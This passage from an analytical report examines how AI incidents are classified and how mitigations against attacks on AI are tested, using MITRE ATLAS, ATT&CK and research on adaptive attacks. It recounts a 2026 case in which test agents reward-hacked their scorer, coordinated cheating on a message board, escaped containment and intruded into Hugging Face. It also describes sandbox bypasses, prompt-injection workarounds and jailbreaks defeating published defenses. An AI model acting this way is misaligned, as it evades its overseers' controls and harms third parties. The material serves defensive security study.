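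From OpenAI's side, part of the event looks more like an error. OpenAI says it did not mean to give agents impossible tasks. Its staff also noticed related activity on June 27, traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. The fullest VERIS record would probably include both an error by OpenAI and hacking by its agents. None of the published technique lists covers the decision to let the test continue, although other AI companies may have the most to learn from it.

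### One incident in one database, seven in another

The AI Incident Database records all of these events as one incident and names OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and one of the two harmed parties. Its editor reasonably inferred the incident date, July 11, from Hugging Face's reference to the weekend before its announcement. The actions Hugging Face recovered begin on July 9, partly because they include preparations on other companies' systems, and OpenAI's account of the escape begins on July 8. These three dates would give different estimates of how quickly companies detect such intrusions.

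The OECD monitor has at least seven entries for the event, so a researcher who counted entries would count this intrusion several times. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated July 20, attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction or misuse". A day later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes it to a "malfunction during testing". Both entries list the same types of harm, but the second lists safety as a concern where the first lists privacy. By August, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) had combined the event with escapes by models from Meta and Anthropic.

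### Why the cause was hard to classify

Cisco classifies the event as Reward Hacking combined with Excessive Agency, because the agents tried to influence the scorer and went beyond the limits of the test. On July 16, Hugging Face thought an attacker might have jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted one, but both explanations turned out to be wrong. If an analyst had been able to apply Cisco's categories that day, the first explanation would have led to a classification of Goal Hijacking. The second would have left no agent failure to classify, because the model would have been following its instructions.

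The best label depends on which agents we consider. The first ones to look for a way to cheat apparently did so without outside direction. Many others joined after reading messages from other agents on an improvised message board. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew took part. A message from another agent arguably counts as outside direction, which would make these cases Goal Hijacking. But many of these agents already had the goal of fooling the scorer, so the messages may have given them only a new method.

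Reward Hacking also describes some of the agents poorly. Several risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others cheat, which an agent pursuing its own score would be unlikely to do. Goal Drift might be the better category for those agents. Cisco's label fairly summarizes the whole event but does not fit all 700 agents well.

### Two lessons to test

The first lesson is that a catalog can record behavior without recording intent. Stealing a password is the same behavior whatever the agent wants the password for, and defenders can look for it in the same way. The tactic columns also fitted reasonably well, because these agents had immediate goals, such as getting in and gaining higher permissions. The only change ATT&CK would need is a term other than "adversary" for whoever pursues those goals.

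But intent still matters for deciding what to do afterwards, and a list of techniques can't establish it. Schneier asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the main US computer-crime law, and compares the event to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. A commenter on his post replies that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, while this one looks more like recklessness.

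Knowing the cause would also have helped OpenAI. On July 5, its staff found that agents had taken control of an internal Artifactory server. The staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known routes and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. This was a reasonable response to a compromised server, but the next agents also had impossible tasks and tended to look for ways around them, and they reached the internet on July 8. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behavior doesn't always "fit neatly" into the usual safety or security categories.

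The second lesson is that nobody can classify an incident by cause until they know the cause. Here that took at least five days from the first announcement, and the details of the motive were still disputed in late August. A scheme that sorts by cause therefore needs an "unknown" option and a dated history of changes. Without the history, an early guess, such as that an attacker used a jailbroken model, may stay in the record after investigators have abandoned it.

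One event can't establish either lesson, and OpenAI itself calls this one an outlier. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, so it ran the models without the safeguards it uses in its products, and the main model was a research prototype trained to be persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

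This is a serious problem for the first lesson. ATT&CK could describe these agents because they behaved like human intruders. An analyst would find nothing to label in most ordinary AI failures, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, because they involve no stolen passwords or network intrusions.

The second lesson probably applies to more cases, but not to all of them. Hugging Face learned the cause fairly quickly because OpenAI had records and came forward. The victim of an agent running on a downloaded model might never learn the cause. But in many ordinary failures, the agent belongs to the company it harms. The owner of the database deleted in July 2025 knew from the start which agent had deleted it and what instructions the agent had received.

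A better test would use varied incidents, most of them routine. Analysts would classify each one from the first public account, then again from the final account. If both lessons hold, the labels for actions and effects should mostly stay the same, while those for causes should often change or start as "unknown".

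## Mitigations: what a mapping claims and how it is tested

After analysts have labeled the steps of an attack, a security team can look up the defenses that the catalog links to each step. A link usually records only an editor's judgment that the defense could help, not evidence that it works. When researchers have tested defenses against attacks on AI, many have turned out to be much weaker than their developers reported.

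### Coverage and efficacy

A mapping links a mitigation to a technique it should counter, so a catalog's mappings form a set of pairs (mitigation, technique). Coverage is the share of techniques that appear in at least one pair:

*coverage = techniques with at least one linked mitigation ÷ all techniques in the catalog*

Security teams often calculate coverage for detections too, by counting the techniques for which they have an alert.

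Efficacy is how much a mitigation lowers an attack's success rate when somebody measures it:

*efficacy = 1 − (success rate with the mitigation ÷ success rate without it)*

If an attack works in 50 of 100 trials against an unprotected chatbot and in 10 of 100 with a filter on, the filter's efficacy is 80%. Measuring efficacy takes an experiment, whereas coverage can be calculated from the catalog alone. The experiment's result applies only to the attacks, model and settings tested.

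Suppose a bank reads that filters mitigate prompt injection and installs a filter on its customer-service chatbot. The pair (filter, prompt injection) could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What would support it | Does the catalog's link supply this? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is relevant | An explanation of how it could interfere with the attack | Usually |
| It lowers the success rate | The same attacks with the filter on and off | No |
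| It is enough | A remaining risk below a limit the bank has set | No |
| It is in place here | An inspection of the bank's own system | No, only the bank can find out |

A filter may do well in laboratory tests and still fail to protect the bank, for example because it reads customers' messages but not the documents the chatbot retrieves. The level of protection needed also depends on the system. Blocking 80% of attacks might be enough for a chatbot that only gives opening hours, but far too little for one that can transfer money.

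### What ATLAS records against prompt injection

ATLAS lists several mitigations against prompt injection (AML.T0051), including guardrails, guidelines, alignment and logging. In MITRE's data file, a link between a mitigation and a technique consists of their numbers, the word "mitigates" and a short description, with no field for a test result.

Guardrails (AML.M0020) are checks that sit between users, tools and the model. MITRE's whole explanation for pairing them with prompt injection is that they "can prevent harmful inputs that can lead to prompt injection". This is a reason to try guardrails, but it includes no estimate of how often they work.

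Guidelines (AML.M0021) are instructions from the developer, such as telling the model to treat retrieved documents as untrusted. MITRE says guidelines can tell the model to refuse unsafe inputs, and uses the same sentence for prompt injection, jailbreaks and the theft of a model's hidden instructions. This doesn't address the main difficulty with prompt injection, which is that the model receives both the guideline and the attacker's instructions as text and may follow the attacker's.

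Alignment (AML.M0022) means training the model to behave as its developers and users want. MITRE recommends combining it with guardrails and guidelines, and warns that fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) can remove its existing alignment.

Logging (AML.M0024) records a model's inputs and outputs and, for an agent, the steps in between. A log can show that a model followed a hidden instruction but can't prevent it, and it is of little use if nobody reads it. MITRE still says that logging "mitigates" attacks, as it does for guardrails, because monitoring can limit the damage and may deter attackers who want to stay hidden. Both reasons are plausible, but separate labels for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack would be more useful to a reader who counts mitigations.

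MITRE also links access control (AML.M0019) to prompt injection. Requiring a login makes it harder for a stranger to type hostile prompts into a company's chatbot, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the attacker only had to email the victim. Because the link applies to prompt injection as a whole, a company could count itself as protected against both kinds of attack when access control helps mainly with one.

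Some explanations elsewhere in the file don't describe a defense. For example, one mitigation is to keep models on a company's own servers instead of installing them on users' devices. For one of the attacks this is meant to counter, MITRE notes only that an attacker with full access to the model could carry it out, so the reader has to work out how the mitigation would help.

Broad mitigations also make coverage easy to claim. MITRE links guardrails to 18 of the 101 techniques, plus five sub-techniques, and defines guardrails to include everything from filtering prompts to checking an agent's permissions. A company that installed one weak filter could therefore claim a mitigation for nearly 18% of the techniques.

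In its guardrails entry, MITRE recommends continuous evaluation and attack exercises. In July 2026 it added a mitigation called AI Red Team (AML.M0035), where it advises teams to define success in advance, record which attacks worked, retest after fixes and turn confirmed failures into permanent tests. Companies that follow this advice will produce the numbers that ATLAS lacks, but its links between mitigations and techniques have no field for recording them.

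### Nine techniques out of ten, and ten attempts

Suppose a catalog has ten techniques and links a mitigation to nine of them, so coverage is 90%. An attacker picks one of the nine. Without the mitigation every attempt would succeed, and with it each attempt has an independent 80% chance of failing. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

A better mitigation lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but repeated attempts raise it again. If a mitigation stops 99% of attempts, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 63% chance in 100.

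Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending a blocked message ten times is no better than sending it once. The company may also close the account after a few suspicious messages. But an attacker who sees which wording the filter blocked can change it, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test messages privately and send only one that gets through.

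Layering defenses helps less when the layers miss the same attacks. Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. However, an attack worded as routine business text might get past both for the same reason. In the worst case, the second filter misses every attack that the first one missed, and the two together still miss 20%.

### What ATT&CK users have learned about coverage

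Security teams have been calculating ATT&CK coverage for years, and several studies have examined how useful it is. An early one, *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam et al., 2024), compared Sigma, a collection of detection rules that security professionals share, with the rules of three commercial products that monitor laptops and servers for signs of an attack. It concluded that many techniques can't be turned into workable rules, so full coverage isn't realistic. It also examined 37 threats for which at least two products had specific rules, and found that products covering the same technique did not consistently cover the same threats.

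The products have changed since then, but MITRE was still working on the problem in 2026. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense included the meaning of "coverage" among its research questions for the year. Feffer (2026), who leads the program's work on detection, offered one answer in *Beyond the Heatmap*. The heatmap is the ATT&CK matrix with covered techniques colored green. Feffer points out that two organizations can color the same technique green while having very different defenses against it.

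She proposes counting a technique's implementations, the distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can type a command, use a script, edit the registry or supply a task file. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's coverage of that technique is 2/8, though the usual heatmap would show the square as fully green.

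Feffer also measures how hard a detection is to evade (robustness) and how well it separates attacks from normal activity (precision). An alert for one particular file name is precise, but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file. An alert for every new scheduled task is much harder to evade, but legitimate tasks will trigger it all day.

Both ideas would carry over to AI fairly easily. Hidden instructions can reach an agent through an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a tool's description, so a filter that checks only emails and web pages would cover two of those four routes. A filter that looks for one known phrase is precise but easy to evade, while one that blocks all outside text is robust but stops the agent from reading email.

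Feffer's calculator analyzes the text of the rules without running any attacks, so its results still don't measure efficacy. It also counts only cataloged implementations. Even so, it exposes a lot of weakness. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense published case studies of 144 Sigma rules for Windows and of the behavior of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group. In the Volt Typhoon study, high coverage of techniques hid gaps in the implementations covered and in the quality of the detections.

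Rules also stop working. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on research covering 14,652 threat detections, 47% of which needed fixing. One in three of the relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps.

An average can also hide where the gaps are. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, collected 333 techniques used by attackers who target healthcare, and found that an older version of ATT&CK gave detection guidance for 294 of them, or 88.3%. For techniques that steal data, it listed an average of five kinds of record in which a defender might see the activity, compared with 0.67 for reconnaissance. They treat this as a mismatch between guidance and attackers' effort. Part of it is probably unavoidable, because an attacker who reads a hospital's public website leaves little for the hospital to find.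 Either way, a hospital can learn very little from the 88.3% about its chances of noticing an attack early.

Coverage scores for AI frameworks need the same caution. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) rates 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. The best framework, from OWASP, scored 65.3% overall, yet the paper also reports that no framework covered a majority of any single category of threat. Both findings can be true only if they measure coverage differently. For instance, if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%. The researchers rated what each framework discusses and didn't test whether its advice stops attacks.

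### Reviews, crosswalks and rules

The weakest way to validate a mapping is to ask an expert whether the mitigation could plausibly help. This takes little effort and should catch links that make no sense, but it misses some errors, even clerical ones. For example, MITRE's guardrails entry cites AML.M0021 for logging, but that is the number for guidelines.

A crosswalk links the entries in one catalog to those in another. Drawing on ATLAS, MITRE's SAFE-AI framework (2025) maps threats against AI systems to controls in NIST's SP 800-53. US federal agencies already have to use SP 800-53, so the crosswalk shows them which of their existing controls may be relevant to a new threat. It also gives auditors specific controls to inspect, which helps them establish whether a mitigation is in place.

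A crosswalk adds no evidence that a control works against an attack, and following a series of reasonable links can lead to an implausible conclusion. For example, access control is relevant to some prompt injection, and SP 800-53 has detailed controls for managing user accounts. An agency that followed both links could conclude that managing its accounts well protects it from hostile instructions in an email.

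*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a program that uses the links between techniques and mitigations in ATLAS to rate how feasible a technique is. An assessor inspects evidence such as configuration files and build logs, and scores each control from 0 to 3. The program then finds the mitigations that ATLAS links to the technique, combines the scores of the related controls, and rates the technique's feasibility, also from 0 to 3. Assessors who enter the same scores always get the same result, and can trace it back to the evidence.

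The researchers proved that the program always gives an answer within the scale, and that raising a control's score never makes an attack look easier. These properties are useful, but they don't show that a stronger control makes the attack harder in practice. That depends on the links in ATLAS, which the proof assumes are correct.

Their experiment shows the difference. They assessed five open-source AI projects, set a group of controls to the highest score and ran their rating program again. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from zero to nine. The researchers had not improved vLLM's security in this part of the experiment, and they did not test either set of ratings with attacks. They also made real changes to copies of some projects, such as adding security scans, but again measured only how the ratings changed.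 They say the ratings are not probabilities and don't allow for attackers who adapt.

The program still helps find missing controls. The worst ratings did not improve in the experiment, because some techniques depended on controls outside the group the researchers had strengthened. A company that looked only at its average score could easily have missed this.

### Replaying known attacks

Emulation means carrying out a known attack on a system with its owner's permission. Secure AI, the collaboration that has expanded ATLAS, began its emulation work with prompt injection against companies' chatbots. Cunningham and Dotter describe plans to publish the emulation code and add it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for running simulated attacks automatically.

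Unlike a review or a crosswalk, emulation can show that a mitigation fails. A team can run the same attack 100 times with a filter off and 100 times with it on to measure how well the filter works. Repetition matters because a model may respond differently to the same text. The test also reveals mistakes such as a filter that somebody installed but never connected to the calendar. The team can rerun a scripted attack whenever the model or its tools change.

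However, a scripted attack doesn't adapt when it fails. A company could pass the test by blocking the exact wording in the script, but an attacker would then use different wording. Passing is therefore evidence that the mitigation stops that attack, but only weak evidence that it stops the technique as a whole.

### Attacks adapted to the defense

An adaptive attack is one developed against a particular defense. Generally, the attacker tries many versions of an attack, sees which come closest to working, changes those and tries again. People can do this by hand, but software is much faster.

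The best-known study of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some added instructions to the prompt, some retrained the model and some filtered its inputs. These approaches resemble the guidelines, alignment and guardrails in ATLAS. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers attacked them using three automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and the human participants beat all of them.

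The tests in the original reports mostly used fixed collections of older attacks, which is roughly what a team does when it replays a script, so the reports were not necessarily dishonest. The difference between nearly zero and more than 90% shows how misleading such a test can be.

The researchers tested the defenses one at a time, whereas a company would normally combine several. They also had skill, computing power and many attempts, so a filter they could defeat might still stop a casual attacker, or slow a serious one long enough to be noticed. Their results are good evidence against relying on any one of these defenses, but they don't show that the defenses are worthless.

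More recent cases in ATLAS follow the same pattern. In one, ChatGPT was not allowed to build web addresses that could carry stolen data, so researchers gave it a list of ready-made addresses to choose from. In another, Anthropic's coding agent ran commands inside a sandbox, but researchers found a different tool that could read files outside it. They also had the agent alter a secret key slightly so that an automatic scanner would miss it. Each defense worked as intended, but the researchers found a way around it. MITRE's entries for guardrails and sandboxing don't mention these workarounds, although a reader choosing between mitigations would want to know about them.

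### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. If the proof showed what NIST announced, no test could ever establish that a guardrail is enough.

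The argument concerns a policy that blocks certain prompts, and a "checker" that verifies statements about them. It has four steps:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. For a blocked prompt *x* and a number *n*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
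3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through every blocked prompt and every possible proof, stops when the checker verifies one, and outputs that prompt.
4. Such a program needs a fixed amount of code plus enough space to store *n*. Storing the number one million takes only 20 bits, so for a large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. But it outputs *x*, and the checker has just verified that no program that short can do so. This is a contradiction.

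So for a large enough *n*, the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

This is a sound conclusion about the lengths of programs. Vassilev then infers that some prompts will evade any policy, which doesn't follow. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. All four steps apply to a chatbot that refuses every prompt, yet no prompt gets past it. Such a chatbot is useless, but it shows that the theorem alone can't prove that every policy can be evaded.

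Vassilev has a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length, and the same gap appears there. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so in principle a list could mark each one as allowed or blocked, but there are far too many for anyone to check them all.

NIST's conclusion may well be true of every useful chatbot, but the evidence for it comes from experiments. Vassilev cites a 2025 competition in which Zou and colleagues invited the public to attack AI agents. About 3% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but when the researchers turned the best attacks into a standard test, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

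The announcement's practical advice is also good whether or not the inference holds. NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails to stop them, and planning to limit the damage and recover quickly when one gets through. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This suggests that any efficacy figure in a catalog needs a date, because a guardrail that did well in March may do badly against attacks found by September.

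The argument applies less to mitigations that don't depend on recognizing a hostile prompt. Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes controls on actions, but no prompt can make an agent delete a database it lacks permission to delete, as long as the permission system works.

### Results in use

The most direct evidence that a mitigation works would come from comparing how much harm organizations suffer with and without it. Such public evidence seems to be scarce for AI, and it is easy to misread. Companies that buy the most protection may be the ones that attackers target most, which would make the protection look harmful. A company that starts keeping logs will probably record more attacks than before, simply because it can now see them.

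A company could measure a new filter's effect more reliably by introducing it gradually, choosing at random which accounts receive it first, and comparing them with the accounts still waiting. It should count legitimate requests that the filter blocked as well as attacks that got through, since staff will find ways around a filter that keeps interrupting their work.

This would work for common attacks, such as fraud against identity checks. For rare ones, a year without an incident is weak evidence that the defenses work. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, but the researchers who found the flaw had already got past Copilot's defenses. For attacks like this, adaptive testing is probably a better guide than waiting to see whether incidents occur.

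### Untested mappings as checklists

There is a reasonable case for publishing untested mappings. With 37 mitigations and 101 techniques, ATLAS has 3,737 possible pairs. Even if only one in ten made sense, testing those would take hundreds of experiments, many of which researchers would have to repeat for each new model. A team that has to secure a chatbot next month can't wait for that. It needs a list of mitigations to consider, and each one only has to be relevant to be worth listing.

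The incidents in ATLAS support this view, since most of the successful attackers used simple methods. A checklist that reminded someone to close a computing cluster left open to the internet would have been useful, and the benefit of closing it is clear without a controlled experiment.

Treating the checklist as a score causes problems. If a customer or regulator asks for 90% coverage, the easiest way to reach it is to adopt broad mitigations with many links, and the checklist gives no reason to prefer effective ones. An instruction telling the model to ignore hostile text and a restriction on what the agent can do each count as one mitigation. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, and attackers have repeatedly defeated defenses like it.

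ATLAS could reduce this problem without removing any links. It already gives each technique a maturity level. A similar level for each link could show whether the mitigation is only a suggestion, has stopped a scripted attack, or has withstood adaptive attacks. Where a test exists, the record could include its date, the model tested, the number of attempts, the attack success rates with and without the mitigation, and the number of legitimate requests blocked. Most links would start at the lowest level, but readers would at least know that those mitigations are only suggestions.

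### Testing when nobody is attacking

The obvious way to measure a mitigation for a non-adversarial failure is by the rate of failure on ordinary tasks, because there is no attack whose success rate it could lower. For a legal chatbot that invents court cases, a tester could ask 1,000 typical questions and count the answers that cite a case that doesn't exist. The tester could then add a check against a database of real cases, ask the questions again, and count both the answers that still cite invented cases and the correct answers that the check blocked.

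Mitigations for rare failures take much more work to test. Suppose an agent deletes something it shouldn't in one task out of 1,000. To show by the usual statistical standards that a mitigation halves this rate, a tester would need about 47,000 tasks with the mitigation and 47,000 without it. A quicker method is to make the failure more likely, for example by giving the agent a copy of a database that has run out of space, or an ambiguous request such as "get rid of it". This shows which mitigations help under difficult conditions, but not how often the failure would happen in normal use.

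A tester can check some mitigations without waiting for the agent to fail. To check whether limited permissions would have prevented the July 2025 database deletion, someone could log in to a copy of the system as the agent, send the delete command and see whether the database rejects it. The result doesn't depend on why the agent sent the command. Guidelines and alignment can't be tested this way, because they work by influencing what the agent decides to do, which can vary from one attempt to the next.

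ATLAS and Cisco both recommend human approval for agents, and testing this mitigation requires testing the reviewers as well as the software. Nguyen and colleagues describe reviewers who receive so many requests that they approve them without looking, and approval screens that show a harmless phrase such as "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a live database directly. A company could mix some harmful requests into a normal day's work, on a system where those requests would do no damage, and count how many the reviewers catch. The result might depend more on the number of requests than on the reviewers' skill.

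Accidents are in one respect easier to test for than attacks, because they don't adapt to the mitigation. A chatbot that fabricates citations, for example, doesn't change how it does so to evade a filter, so a fixed set of test questions should remain useful for longer than a fixed set of attacks. Reward hacking is an exception, because agents may look for a way around the mitigation, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 after the company closed the routes it knew about. To test a mitigation against reward hacking, developers would have to give an agent a task it can complete only by getting around the mitigation, and allow it as many attempts as they would allow a human attacker.
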